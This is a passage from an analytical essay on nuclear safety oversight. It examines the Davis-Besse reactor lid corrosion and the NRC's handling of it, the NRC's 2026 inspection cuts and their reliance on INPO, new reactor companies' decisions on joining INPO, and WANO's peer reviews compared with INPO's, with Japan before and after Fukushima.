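or about 1 in 18,500 a year. Davis-Besse's estimated risk from all other causes was between 1 in 25,000 and about 1 in 15,000 a year, so on the NRC's own figures the nozzles roughly doubled the danger.

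The NRC calculated that the seven extra weeks added a probability of about 1 in 200,000, though seven weeks' share of the yearly figure is closer to 1 in 140,000. Its guidance on temporary exceptions to a plant's operating limits suggested a maximum of 1 in 2 million. The yearly figure was also more than five times the level above which the NRC would generally refuse to change a licence. Officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary and the NRC had allowed much higher risks elsewhere, but they had not recorded this reasoning when they made the decision.

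Three engineering professors who reviewed the estimate for GAO thought it was too low, mainly because it considered cracks but not corrosion of the lid. The NRC knew that leaking coolant had already caused corrosion at French plants. The estimate also had no margin of error, and the professors thought a proper one would have been so wide that the number would have been of little use.

We don't know how much the number influenced the decision. Some officials told GAO that they had relied on it heavily, but another who supported the delay said he had ignored it. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its reasons for accepting the offer until December 2002, a year later.

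### The cavity and the restart

FirstEnergy shut the reactor in mid-February 2002 and found cracks in three nozzles, about as many as the NRC's staff had expected. In early March a machine was repairing one of them when the nozzle tipped sideways, which solid steel around it should have prevented. Workers then found a cavity about the size of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through the lid to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining, which was never meant to hold the reactor's pressure, had bulged and begun to crack. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, and the agency later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

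If the lining had given way, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole. Emergency systems should have coped with that, but if they had failed, the core would probably have melted.

On 13 March the NRC wrote to FirstEnergy setting out its expectations, including that the company get the agency's approval before restarting the plant, according to the inspection team's report, NRC (2002). A special panel drew up a checklist that required FirstEnergy to replace the lid, correct the programmes that had let the corrosion happen, and show that the plant was ready to run. The panel also made the company assess its safety culture, meaning the habits and attitudes that determine whether safety problems get the attention they deserve. In a survey in November 2003, about 17% of workers still thought managers cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues.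 The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, on condition that an independent assessor examine the plant's safety culture every year for five years.

By then the shutdown had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, more than half of it for replacement electricity. In 2005 the NRC fined the company a record $5.45 million. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million to settle with the Justice Department, and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001 to keep the plant running. Together the two payments came to about 5% of the cost of the shutdown, so, as at Peach Bottom, the wait for permission to restart was the most expensive part of the punishment.

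### What the inquiries found

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002), which examined why nobody had prevented the corrosion, describes many warnings at the plant. Airborne boric acid and rust kept clogging the filters of the radiation monitors, which failed hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. Staff cleaned the building's air coolers 28 times in about two and a half years, and the work became routine. Leaks from unknown sources were several times their usual level, though well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak responsible for most of the damage was only 0.025 gallons a minute.

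FirstEnergy had also left the lid hard to inspect. Workers could see it only through small openings near its edge. An engineer proposed larger openings in 1990, but managers cancelled the work. Someone proposed it again in 1994, and managers deferred it at least 11 times. Between 1991 and 2001 the plant's engineering staff fell from 218 to 123. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, workers tried to wash the boric acid off the lid, but they had the cleaning equipment for only one day and some of the acid stayed. The company still recorded the job as complete.

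The task force blamed the plant for not giving safety problems proper attention, the NRC for not putting together the information it had, and the NRC, the plant and the industry for failing to follow up experience at other reactors. The task force did not examine the decision to drop the shutdown order in detail, partly because the NRC's inspector general was already doing so.

The inspector general reported in December 2002 that the NRC had made the decision largely to reduce what an early shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC disputed this. GAO reviewed the agency's files for its 2004 report and found nothing that supported or refuted the NRC's position, because officials had kept no record of the meeting at which they made the decision. GAO concluded that the process behind the decision "lacked credibility", but did not say that the decision itself was wrong.

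These inquiries agree more than they first appear to. The task force found that FirstEnergy had put production ahead of safety at the plant, and the inspector general believed that the NRC had then given too much weight to the company's costs. GAO could not confirm that cost was a large part of the NRC officials' motive, but this is weaker evidence for the NRC than it sounds, because the agency left no record of its reasons. Still, it would be normal for officials to consider costs before closing a plant, and the inspector general's conclusion about their motive remains an unconfirmed judgement.

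The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power, was less cautious. In *Davis-Besse*, a presentation to the NRC, it accused FirstEnergy of "deliberate neglect" and focused on the abandoned order as a failure of enforcement.

The task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency's senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. One of the two they rejected was a review of how companies weigh economic factors when deciding on repairs. The NRC also rejected two of GAO's recommendations. It thought that it had enough guidance on when to close a plant, and that judging a company's safety culture would be subjective and would involve the agency in the company's management.

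### Whether risk-informed oversight was to blame

The corrosion had started by 1998, at least two years before the new oversight process, so the new process did not cause it. The old process had already missed the corrosion, and under it too the NRC rated Davis-Besse a good performer and therefore inspected it less. In 1999 NRC inspectors noted the rust in the monitor filters and called it a "distraction to plant personnel".

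The new process did make the corrosion harder to catch in its last two years. Inspectors could no longer discuss minor matters in their reports, so the reports after April 2000 did not mention the leaks, which were below the legal limit. The NRC also dropped its procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid, though inspectors had rarely used it. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers found the hole.

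But a different set of rules would not have helped inspectors who did not recognise the warning signs. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, a FirstEnergy official said, he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember seeing it, but told GAO that he would not have thought it significant and would have assumed the company would clean up the acid. The NRC's regional office was short of staff and busy with plants it considered worse, and the agency's inspection hours had fallen by more than a third between 1995 and 2001. Some of these cuts may have come from the same wish for lighter regulation that produced the new process, so staffing and policy are hard to separate completely.

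The NRC told GAO that it has to rely on utilities for complete and accurate information. FirstEnergy's false statements help explain why the agency let the reactor run past December 2001, but they explain much less about the years before, when the NRC's own inspectors knew about the leaks, the filters and the coolers. The bad risk estimate also affected only the last seven weeks of operation, and most of the damage must already have happened by then.

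The best explanation is that FirstEnergy neglected the lid and the NRC's staff misjudged signs they had seen. The new process then made those signs less likely to reach anyone who understood them. Risk-informed thinking did harm in one respect, because it can only account for failures that someone has already imagined, and nobody had included a corroding lid in the calculation for Davis-Besse.

### What INPO missed

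INPO should have been in a better position than the NRC to see what was wrong. It did not need a violation to raise a concern, and many of the faults at Davis-Besse were the kind its evaluations cover, such as overstretched engineers, repairs put off for years and managers who accepted faulty equipment. It evaluated plants about every two years, so its teams probably visited at least once, and more likely twice, while the acid was eating into the lid.

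Because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, the public cannot check what those teams told FirstEnergy. The task force reported that some "third-party reviews" of the plant had noted its long history of leaks but had not connected the symptoms. It did not say whether INPO was among the reviewers. According to GAO's 2006 report, NRC staff use INPO's evaluations to check whether they have missed anything. Yet the NRC went on treating Davis-Besse as a good performer. Either INPO's reports contained no serious warning about the plant or the inspectors who read them did not act on it. I think the first is more likely, because many other people had misread the same signs, but the evidence is thin.

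The industry's other safeguard, the sharing of operating experience, also failed. Davis-Besse did not deal with a November 2001 report of cracking at Oconee until its own cavity had come to light, and many of its staff did not know that wet boric acid had badly corroded other reactors. The plant had its own warning in 1998, when acid badly corroded three of the nuts on a valve and dissolved one of them completely. One of its engineers presented the lessons at an industry workshop in May 2001 and ended with "May your boric acid always be white!", although the acid on the reactor lid had been red and brown a year earlier.

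INPO responded by putting more weight on safety culture. In 2004 it published principles for a strong nuclear safety culture, which utilities could use to examine their own attitudes and decisions.

Davis-Besse is therefore poor evidence that a softer regulator left INPO unable to get utilities to act. Nothing on the public record shows that INPO pressed FirstEnergy to fix the problem and that FirstEnergy refused because it did not fear the NRC. A federal threat can make a company act on a warning, but it does little if nobody gives one. The abandoned shutdown order may have mattered more for the future, since every utility could see that the NRC had drafted it and withdrawn it after the company made an offer, though they could also see what the following two years cost FirstEnergy.

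### GAO's verdict in 2006

Four years after the discovery, GAO judged that the new process had improved the NRC's oversight. Inspections focused better on what mattered to safety, and the public could follow each plant's results on a website. GAO's main criticism was that the process was still not good enough at detecting early signs of decline before equipment failed. Inspectors told GAO that plants often declined because of complacent managers, human error or a poor system for correcting problems.

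By then the NRC had partly changed its mind about safety culture. It had begun to look more closely at whether findings shared a cause, such as workers not following procedures, and to assess safety culture more directly at the worst-performing plants. Some in the industry objected that this would make oversight subjective again. The objection is fair, because the new process was meant to replace subjective ratings. But most of the early signs of trouble at Davis-Besse were matters of judgement, and a regulator that records only what it can measure has to leave such signs to INPO.

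## Fewer NRC inspections and new companies outside INPO

In March 2026, twenty years after GAO's review, the NRC voted for changes that cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, and its chairman defended them partly by pointing to INPO. If utilities listen to INPO partly because they fear the NRC, the cuts could weaken INPO.

### The order to reform the NRC

The push for lighter oversight came from Congress as well as the White House. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a bipartisan law meant to speed up reactor construction, told the NRC to report on how it could improve its inspections. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to rewrite its regulations and revise the Reactor Oversight Process, its colour-coded rating system. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026),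 the revision was to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The industry supported the order and, in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), asked for fewer inspections at plants that perform well and for security drills run by the plants themselves.

The administration also tightened its control of the NRC. Adam Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* describes a February 2025 order that required independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit regulatory decisions to the White House before finalizing them. In June the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. An official from the administration's cost-cutting team reportedly said he expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved.

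Stein thinks much of the resulting argument misunderstands the NRC, because presidents have always chosen its commissioners and Congress has always pressured them. He cares more about the agency's independence from the industry and its internal checks. Ho Nieh, who became the NRC's chairman in January 2026, said at its March conference that working with the rest of the government on energy goals was "not pressure" but "purpose".

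The dispute matters to INPO because the threat of federal regulation is credible only if regulators are willing to use their legal power. A commissioner who has seen a colleague dismissed may be slower to close a reactor when the White House wants more electricity. That is only a guess about motives, and none of these events concerned enforcement at an operating plant.

By December 2026 the NRC had adopted some of the new regulations. One lets companies applying for commercial reactor licences reuse safety data from Energy and Defense Department projects, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports. Another sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings and applies to cases announced from 3 December, according to National Law Review's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure*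 (2026).

A third would narrow the work of the NRC's outside panel of reactor experts from February 2027, unless the agency received significant objections by 17 December (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026). The panel is one of the internal checks that Stein wants to protect. In September, gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reported that the NRC had also proposed a broader overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules for both existing and new plants. The inspection cuts moved faster because the commissioners could make them by a vote, without writing a regulation.

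### What the Commission cut

The oversight process began in 2000 with about 2,165 hours of routine inspection a year at each site. That rose to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 and had fallen to 2,012 by early 2026, according to Bradley Crowell's published written vote, *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total cut at 38%, including savings from 2025 and from changes to security inspections. A 38% cut from 2,012 hours would leave about 1,250.

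Engineering inspections, in which specialists check whether safety equipment would work when needed, shrank much more. The NRC's staff had proposed cutting them from 280 hours a year to 175. At Nieh's urging, the commissioners kept the 175-hour inspection but scheduled it every three years, an average of about 58 hours a year. Crowell and Matthew Marzano, another commissioner, had wanted to keep it annual.

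The staff also wanted to drop a separate team inspection of how well each plant finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it, but with two inspectors instead of four, and every three years instead of every two. David Wright, in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, supported the cuts in general but thought a plant's resident inspectors could not replace the fresh view of a visiting team.

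Inspectors will also record fewer minor faults in their public reports, though utilities must still correct them. Earlier in 2026, the Commission decided that several white findings, the mildest of the serious ratings, would no longer add up to move a plant into a stricter oversight category. White findings that a utility discovers itself no longer count towards the plant's category. Security inspections fell by about half. By 2028 the plants will run their own mock attacks while the NRC watches, much as the industry had asked.

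The Commission also left future changes to the staff. According to Morgan Lewis, the staff may report these changes to the commissioners in notes that the NRC does not always publish. A further cut could therefore attract much less attention than this one did.

### How the argument becomes circular

Immediately before joining the Commission, Nieh was an officer of the utility Southern Nuclear on loan to INPO, according to the NRC's *Chairman Ho Nieh*. He told the March conference that his experience at the NRC, a utility and INPO made him confident in the changes, because the companies and INPO had performed so well. He has also called INPO far more intrusive than the NRC.

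Nieh had relied on the industry in a similar way before the inspection vote. In *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025), he wrote that the NRC already had "sufficient awareness" of safety culture at the plants, partly through its own inspectors and partly through industry organisations that monitor it more closely. He advised against looking for objective ways to measure safety culture, because the NRC has few experts in the subject.

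The reasoning is sound if INPO would be just as strong without the NRC. But if INPO's strength depends partly on NRC oversight, the agency is using that strength as a reason to cut some of the oversight that produces it. The NRC made a similar choice in 1982, when it cut back a few management inspections because INPO was doing the same work, but this time it is cutting more than a third of its routine inspection hours.

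In the earlier example, ignoring INPO raised the probability of a $200 million shutdown by 0.1, so the manager was better off making a $12 million repair. If this extra risk falls by 38%, in line with the inspection hours, the expected loss is $12.4 million and the repair is barely worth its cost. If it falls by half, the expected loss is $10 million and he is better off waiting.

The risk probably won't fall in proportion to the hours. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, and the NRC can also learn about problems from breakdowns and whistleblowers, as it did at Peach Bottom. The manager still has to face INPO, the insurer and the other chief executives. But by this calculation, a cut in inspections could change how a utility responds to INPO, even if INPO and the NRC's legal powers stayed the same.

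Robert Willard, INPO's chief executive, did not seem worried about losing this support. He told the March conference that the NRC was "moving in exactly the correct direction". However, he was sharing the stage with the NRC's chairman, and he also urged the audience to protect the regulator's standing.

Marzano (2026) came closest to identifying the problem in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, writing that the changes meant "greater reliance on licensees" to find and correct their own faults, and that the NRC should therefore review its agreement with INPO. The Commission adopted his suggestion in its decision memorandum, but scheduled the review to follow an assessment due in December 2028. Until then, the NRC will rely more on the industry under an agreement made before the cuts.

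### Whether the inspections were worth their cost

The reformers' best evidence is the plants' safety record. Douglas Weaver, in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, points out that inspection hours stayed roughly level after 2000 while unplanned shutdowns, serious findings and events that could have led to an accident all declined. Utilities also added emergency equipment after the Fukushima accident. He concludes that better plants need less inspection.

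Inspections can also take money away from safety. Nieh told the March conference that when he first joined Southern Nuclear, he found nearly $1 million of work planned only to answer inspectors' questions, though no inspector had found a violation. He thought the company would have done better to spend the money on making its equipment more reliable. One case does not show how common this is, but reformers have this kind of cost in mind when they call oversight burdensome.

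Weaver's figures show that plants improved without a lasting increase in inspection, but not that they would have improved with a third less, because the NRC never tried that. Crowell's figures weaken that inference further, since inspection hours peaked in the middle of the period.

Marzano adds that the low number of serious findings is a poor measure of the value of engineering inspections. Inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so a successful inspection produces a minor finding and a repair. Recent inspections had found poor preventive maintenance, inadequate testing and weak control of ageing equipment. But he does not say how many of these faults the utilities or INPO would have found anyway, and without that number neither side can show how much the inspections added.

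Crowell's broader objection is that INPO's work should complement the NRC's inspections, not replace them. He wrote that before Three Mile Island, the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the ones already running. The agency is again moving staff from oversight to licensing. FedScoop reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more jobs. Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows".

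Even so, Crowell and Marzano both voted for most of the changes. The critics inside the Commission thought it was cutting too much too soon, but not abolishing the backstop. The NRC can still close a plant, and it still acts on safety culture. In 2026 it found that workers in two departments at Palisades, in Michigan, might be reluctant to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation, and it gave the owner, Holtec, 30 days to submit a plan, according to Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026). But Holtec is trying to bring Palisades back from decommissioning, so the NRC has more leverage there, and more reason to look closely, than at a plant that has run without trouble for years.

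### Reactor companies that start outside both bodies

Established utilities were INPO members long before the cuts. New companies have to decide whether to join, and they are doing so while the NRC works out how it will oversee them. In April 2026 Camacho asked all nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme for advanced reactors about INPO. Their answers were:

| Answer in April 2026 | Companies |
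|---|---|
| Already in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers | Natura Resources |
| Hoped to join, perhaps that year | Oklo |
| Might join, but made no commitment | Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy |
| Replied without saying | Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy |
| Did not reply | Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics |

Aalo said it would use INPO's best practices while it waited to learn how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work for the NRC, said the newcomers are also reluctant because they have not seen how INPO makes plants more reliable, so they tend to regard it as more red tape.

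INPO's Jeff Place was more optimistic. The supplier programme had 11 members, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. He said that together they made up most of the leading companies in the new nuclear market, but conceded that INPO had not yet spoken to some of the companies in the pilot.

In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member. Its *CEO Statement* (2026) says it joined in support of Kemmerer Unit 1, the plant it is building. TerraPower was not one of the nine, and it was much further along in NRC licensing. According to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, it had received its construction permit in March, started construction in April and planned to apply for an operating licence by March 2028.

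That month the American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC* reported that three of the pilot companies, Antares, Valar and Aalo, had achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. None of the three had committed to INPO in April. The companies could do this without an NRC licence because the Energy Department authorises these test reactors. In August the department admitted 13 more projects to a similar route.

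This fits the federal explanation fairly well, because the company with the NRC permit joined INPO and three companies without a permit ran reactors first. But TerraPower also has a large commercial plant to insure and staff, and INPO's members can help it find experienced operators. The pilot companies may join when they reach the same stage. If they start selling electricity and still don't join, that would be stronger evidence that a shared reputation is not enough to bring companies into INPO.

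The rules they are waiting for may also be lighter. Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC is still developing its oversight of advanced reactors and may not need resident inspectors at them. Lighter oversight could well make sense for small reactors, since an accident at one would probably release less radiation. But after an accident, the public may not distinguish small reactors from large ones, and the established utilities would share the damage to nuclear power's reputation.

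### How anyone would know who was right

A few years without an accident will be very weak evidence that lighter oversight is safe. Suppose each reactor in a fleet of 100 has a 1 in 25,000 chance of core damage a year, the lower of the estimates for Davis-Besse before its nozzles cracked. The fleet then has about a 98.8% chance of going three years without core damage. If lighter oversight made every reactor three times as dangerous, that chance would still be 96.5%, and if it made them ten times as dangerous, 89%. Likewise, one accident in 2027 would not prove that the cuts had caused it.

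Decline also takes time. Millstone got worse for years before its reactors shut down, and the acid at Davis-Besse went unnoticed for at least four years. An assessment in December 2028 may be too early to catch a similar case, and it will come before the first three-year round of inspections ends. Marzano had asked for a second assessment in December 2029.

The NRC's ratings will be a poor guide because the agency has changed how it counts findings. With inspectors recording fewer minor faults and white findings no longer combining to lower a plant's rating, the public record would look better even if no plant improved. Crowell wanted the staff to say by the end of 2026 which indicators they would use and what would count as a bad result. The Commission ordered an assessment but did not include Crowell's requirement.

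Counts of unplanned shutdowns and safety equipment failures would be more useful, especially for the worst plants, because an industry average can hide a few plants that are getting worse. The reformers would have a good case if these counts stayed low into the 2030s and the remaining inspection teams found that neglected repairs were not building up. The critics would have a good case if a breakdown exposed problems that INPO had raised years earlier and the utility had not fixed.

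INPO already has the most useful information, the share of weaknesses found in one evaluation that are still there at the next. It could publish that share for the whole industry without naming any plant. A rise after 2026 would suggest that some utilities had been acting on INPO's findings because of the NRC.

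## WANO and the difference a national regulator makes

It will take years to find out whether fewer NRC inspections weaken INPO. But national regulators already vary widely in strength, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a body much like INPO, reviews nuclear plants in other countries. If INPO's influence comes from the NRC, WANO's reviews should have less influence where the national regulator is weak. Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident looks like the obvious test.

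### How WANO works

The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 affected nuclear companies worldwide in roughly the way Three Mile Island had affected American ones. It turned the public against reactors that had little in common with the Soviet design, and Western and Soviet operators realised how little they knew about each other's plants. In May 1989 companies from both sides founded WANO, a non-profit association with its head office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. INPO runs the Atlanta centre, whose members include the US utilities and companies in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China.

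WANO's main service is the peer review. A team drawn mostly from other members' plants watches how a plant works, compares it with written standards and reports its strengths and weaknesses. Reviews began as a voluntary pilot in 1991 and later became an obligation of membership, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, says that for years the goal was to review every reactor at least once every six years. It also notes that WANO is not a regulator and has no direct association with governments.

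If a member ignores a finding, WANO can do little except press its executives, offer help and check again at the next visit. Rollenhagen (2003), a Swedish researcher who studied the reviews, wrote that their main purpose was to help plants make their own improvements. In October 2011, members agreed on "sanctions to apply for non-compliance", according to *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011), a reposted news report. No suspension or expulsion has become public since.

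Expelling a member would also do little to protect the others, because WANO could no longer monitor the plant it most needed to watch. In a country with a weak regulator, there might be nobody competent left to watch it. INPO can suspend a US utility with less risk because the NRC would keep inspecting the plant.

### WANO and INPO side by side

| | INPO in the United States | WANO |
|---|---|---|
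| Regulator | The NRC licenses every plant | Each country has its own |
| Frequency of visits | About every two years | A review every six years as the goal before 2011, then every four years with a follow-up halfway |
| Emergency planning | Part of the evaluation | Part of the review only since the Fukushima reforms |
| Who learns the results | The company, the shared insurer and, through the grades, the other chief executives | The company, and more recently other chief executives in broad terms |
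| Insurance | The shared insurer requires membership and uses the ratings to set premiums | No single insurer covers the members |
| Final sanction | Suspension, which would put the company's insurance at risk | Sanctions agreed in 2011, with no known use |
| Hidden breach of the law | INPO makes sure the NRC finds out | WANO has no direct tie to the national regulator |

The last row matters most if a plant conceals something. INPO's duty to report a breach gives a US manager a reason not to hide one from INPO's teams, and the NRC can act on what it learns. A September 2012 agreement lets WANO and the IAEA exchange information, but the IAEA cannot fine a company or close a plant.

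The two bodies also differ in staff per reactor. WANO had about 170 staff for more than 400 reactors in 2011 and now has roughly 420 for about 460, a little under one for each reactor. INPO has around 375 for fewer than 100 US reactors, nearly four for each, although some of its staff work on plants abroad. A WANO review could therefore be weaker than an INPO evaluation simply because WANO has fewer people per reactor to prepare it and follow it up.

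### Japan before Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran 17 reactors, six of them at Fukushima Daiichi. It belonged to WANO, and from 2005 the Japanese industry also had its own review body, the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute. The IAEA listed the institute's reviews, along with INPO's, among the outside reviews a plant could host between WANO visits. Like a US utility, TEPCO had visits from its peers and access to other companies' experience. The reports are confidential, so we don't know what the reviewers told TEPCO.

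Japan's regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which the government created in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the ministry that also promoted nuclear power. Japan had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that calls for an effective separation between regulating nuclear power and promoting it.

The agency could nevertheless close a reactor. In 2002 it announced that TEPCO had falsified inspection records to hide cracks, and it later ordered one Fukushima Daiichi reactor to stay shut for a year because the company had cheated on a containment test. By the spring of 2003 TEPCO had stopped all 17 of its reactors for inspection. ERIA (2020), an Asian research institute, sets out the chronology of TEPCO's troubles beside that of Millstone. As at Peach Bottom, the discovery began with an outsider who worked at the plant. He was an inspector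 who had worked for General Electric, and he wrote to the ministry in 2000. Officials took two years to make the matter public, and in the meantime they let TEPCO learn who he was.

A Japanese manager could therefore expect trouble for forging records if someone reported it and the ministry acted, but he had much less reason to expect it for failing to prepare for a disaster that the rules did not cover. Two official inquiries into the March 2011 accident found that Japan's regulation had failed to ensure such preparation.

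In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the defences were designed for about six. The company asked for further study instead of building protection, and gave the regulator the figure only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The parliament's independent commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and thought that placing the regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power had made matters worse. It also found that the regulators had once asked the companies to supply reasons why plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of power, which later disabled the cooling at Fukushima.

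The government's inquiry, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, reported the same month. It focused less on collusion than on a shared failure to imagine the accident, but it too criticised the authorities for leaving preparation for severe accidents to the companies' voluntary efforts. The companies had drawn up such measures since the 1990s, mostly for equipment failures and mistakes inside the plant and not for earthquakes and floods. They had kept their voluntary commitment in the form that cost them least, and the government did not make them extend it.

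This supports the view that self-regulation needs a regulator behind it, but it shows less about WANO than it might seem to, because there is no evidence that WANO's reviewers warned TEPCO about the sea wall and that TEPCO ignored them. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, said in April 2011 that the industry had been overconfident and that WANO had not yet applied the lessons of past accidents to reactor design. WANO later said that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but had exposed gaps in its work, including emergency preparedness, severe accidents and, to some extent, design.

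So the case has the same flaw as Davis-Besse, where no INPO warning is known to have been ignored. A tougher Japanese regulator would probably have helped by requiring TEPCO to raise its defences, not by making TEPCO listen to WANO.

### What changed after 2011

WANO's members met in Shenzhen, China, in October 2011 and unanimously approved reforms that a commission of 14 senior executives had proposed. According to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*, the main reforms were more frequent reviews, a wider scope that included severe accidents, and a review of every member's head office within six years. Head offices matter because the people who decide what to spend on a plant usually work there. The TEPCO executives who received the tsunami estimate, for example, were in Tokyo.

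WANO carried out much of this. By 2013 it was moving to a review every four years with a follow-up in between, as Dalrymple reported after interviewing its new chairman, Jacques Regaldo, and managing director, Ken Ellis. WANO teams now visit plants outside the United States about as often as INPO teams visit US plants. In September 2014 WANO's board approved grading plants, which WANO called one of the most challenging reforms and a "cultural shift".

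WANO also copied some of INPO's peer pressure. At the 2017 general meeting, chief executives shared information on the industry's performance, which WANO's chief executive, Peter Prozesky, said "helps to apply peer pressure to those that need to move forward" (World Nuclear News, *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*). But the general meeting is held only every two years, and a chief executive has less reason to be embarrassed in front of strangers from 30 countries than in front of colleagues he meets every November.

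Other reforms went less far. WANO says that it and its members completed all twelve of their post-Fukushima projects, including "design safety fundamentals" and "transparency and visibility". But according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safety seven years on*, WANO's teams in 2018 used design information in their reviews and still did not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it. WANO also kept its review reports private, although Vladimir Asmolov, then its president, had said in June 2012 that it should publish them. Regaldo refused, telling Dalrymple that "People say things differently when they know what they say is public." He also would not share the results of WANO's review of its own offices.

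The Japanese industry set up the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI) in November 2012 to replace its earlier review body. World Nuclear News' *Japanese industry bolsters nuclear safety cooperation* reported that JANSI would work much like INPO, with advice from WANO, and that Makoto Yagi, speaking for the utilities, admitted to "insufficient efforts in the past". *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices* (Zhou, Luo and Lee, 2026) reports that the Japanese industry concluded that operators had aimed to meet the legal minimum instead of learning from others, a diagnosis close to the Kemeny Commission's.

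JANSI copied several of INPO's methods. Its teams review plants, track the weaknesses they find and compare companies. JANSI (2013) planned to share safety issues found at one company with the chief executives of the rest. It has since added monitoring between reviews, which is meant to catch a decline early and feeds into WANO's system. If a weakness persists, JANSI encourages the company to ask for help, according to Zhou and colleagues. INPO, by contrast, can go to the company's board and suspend its membership.

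In March 2024 Kagaku Shimbun, a Japanese science newspaper, reported that JANSI was revising the long-term strategy it had adopted in 2019. That strategy describes a future in which JANSI leads safety improvements as the industry's self-regulatory organisation. More than eleven years after its founding, JANSI was still working towards the position INPO had reached in its first decade or so. Many Japanese reactors were idle for most of that time, so JANSI's reviewers had fewer running plants to judge.

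Japan replaced its regulator too. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012, outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power, and no reactor could restart without satisfying it. In April 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving fuel at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures there. The order kept the plant from restarting, and the regulator lifted it in December 2023. Until then, TEPCO faced the kind of targeted threat that Philadelphia Electric had faced at Peach Bottom.

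The two changes came within three months of each other, so Japan's experience doesn't show which had more effect. If Japanese plants now act on JANSI's findings more readily than they did on its predecessor's, JANSI may be better at its job, or the utilities may be trying to satisfy the new regulator. The memory of the accident is also a powerful motive.

### Whether the regulator explains the difference

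If WANO's findings carry less weight than INPO's, a weak national regulator is only one possible reason. WANO works in many languages, so a team may misunderstand a maintenance crew, or its report may lose force in translation. National pride may make it easier for managers to dismiss criticism from foreigners. WANO also has fewer people per plant than INPO.

State ownership complicates the comparison further. When a regulator keeps a reactor shut, a private company's shareholders lose money, but if the state owns the company, the loss falls on the government that also employs the regulator, and ministers may want the electricity more than the repair. But a state that owns a plant can also order its managers to fix a problem that breaks no rule, which the NRC cannot do.

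Some of WANO's progress suggests that members respond to each other even without a regulator. Regaldo said in 2013 that some reactors used to report no events to WANO, but that there were now "no 'silent units'". But reporting an event costs little, and the calculations about free riding suggest that a company will do it to please its peers well before it will spend $12 million on their advice.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to a test by comparing how Japan, China and South Korea have taken up WANO's practices, with the United States as the benchmark. Their scale has three levels. At the lowest, companies describe problems in the same terms. At the middle level, their procedures for handling lessons fit together. At the highest, they build those lessons into training and daily work.

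| Country | What mainly drives improvement | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Peer review through JANSI | Between middle and highest |
| China | The regulator, through licensing and a national database of events | Between middle and highest |
| South Korea | Regulator, technical experts and operator working together, with a national system that tracks corrections | Close to highest |

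South Korea comes closest to being a country where plants seem to act on outside criticism under an active regulator. Its tracking system lets the authorities check that a plant has made a correction and that it worked. Japan has the body most like INPO but does not rank above the other two, which is mild evidence that public authority matters more than copying INPO's form. South Korea's case also suggests that language and state ownership are not decisive obstacles, since its reactors belong to a state-controlled company whose staff do not work in English.

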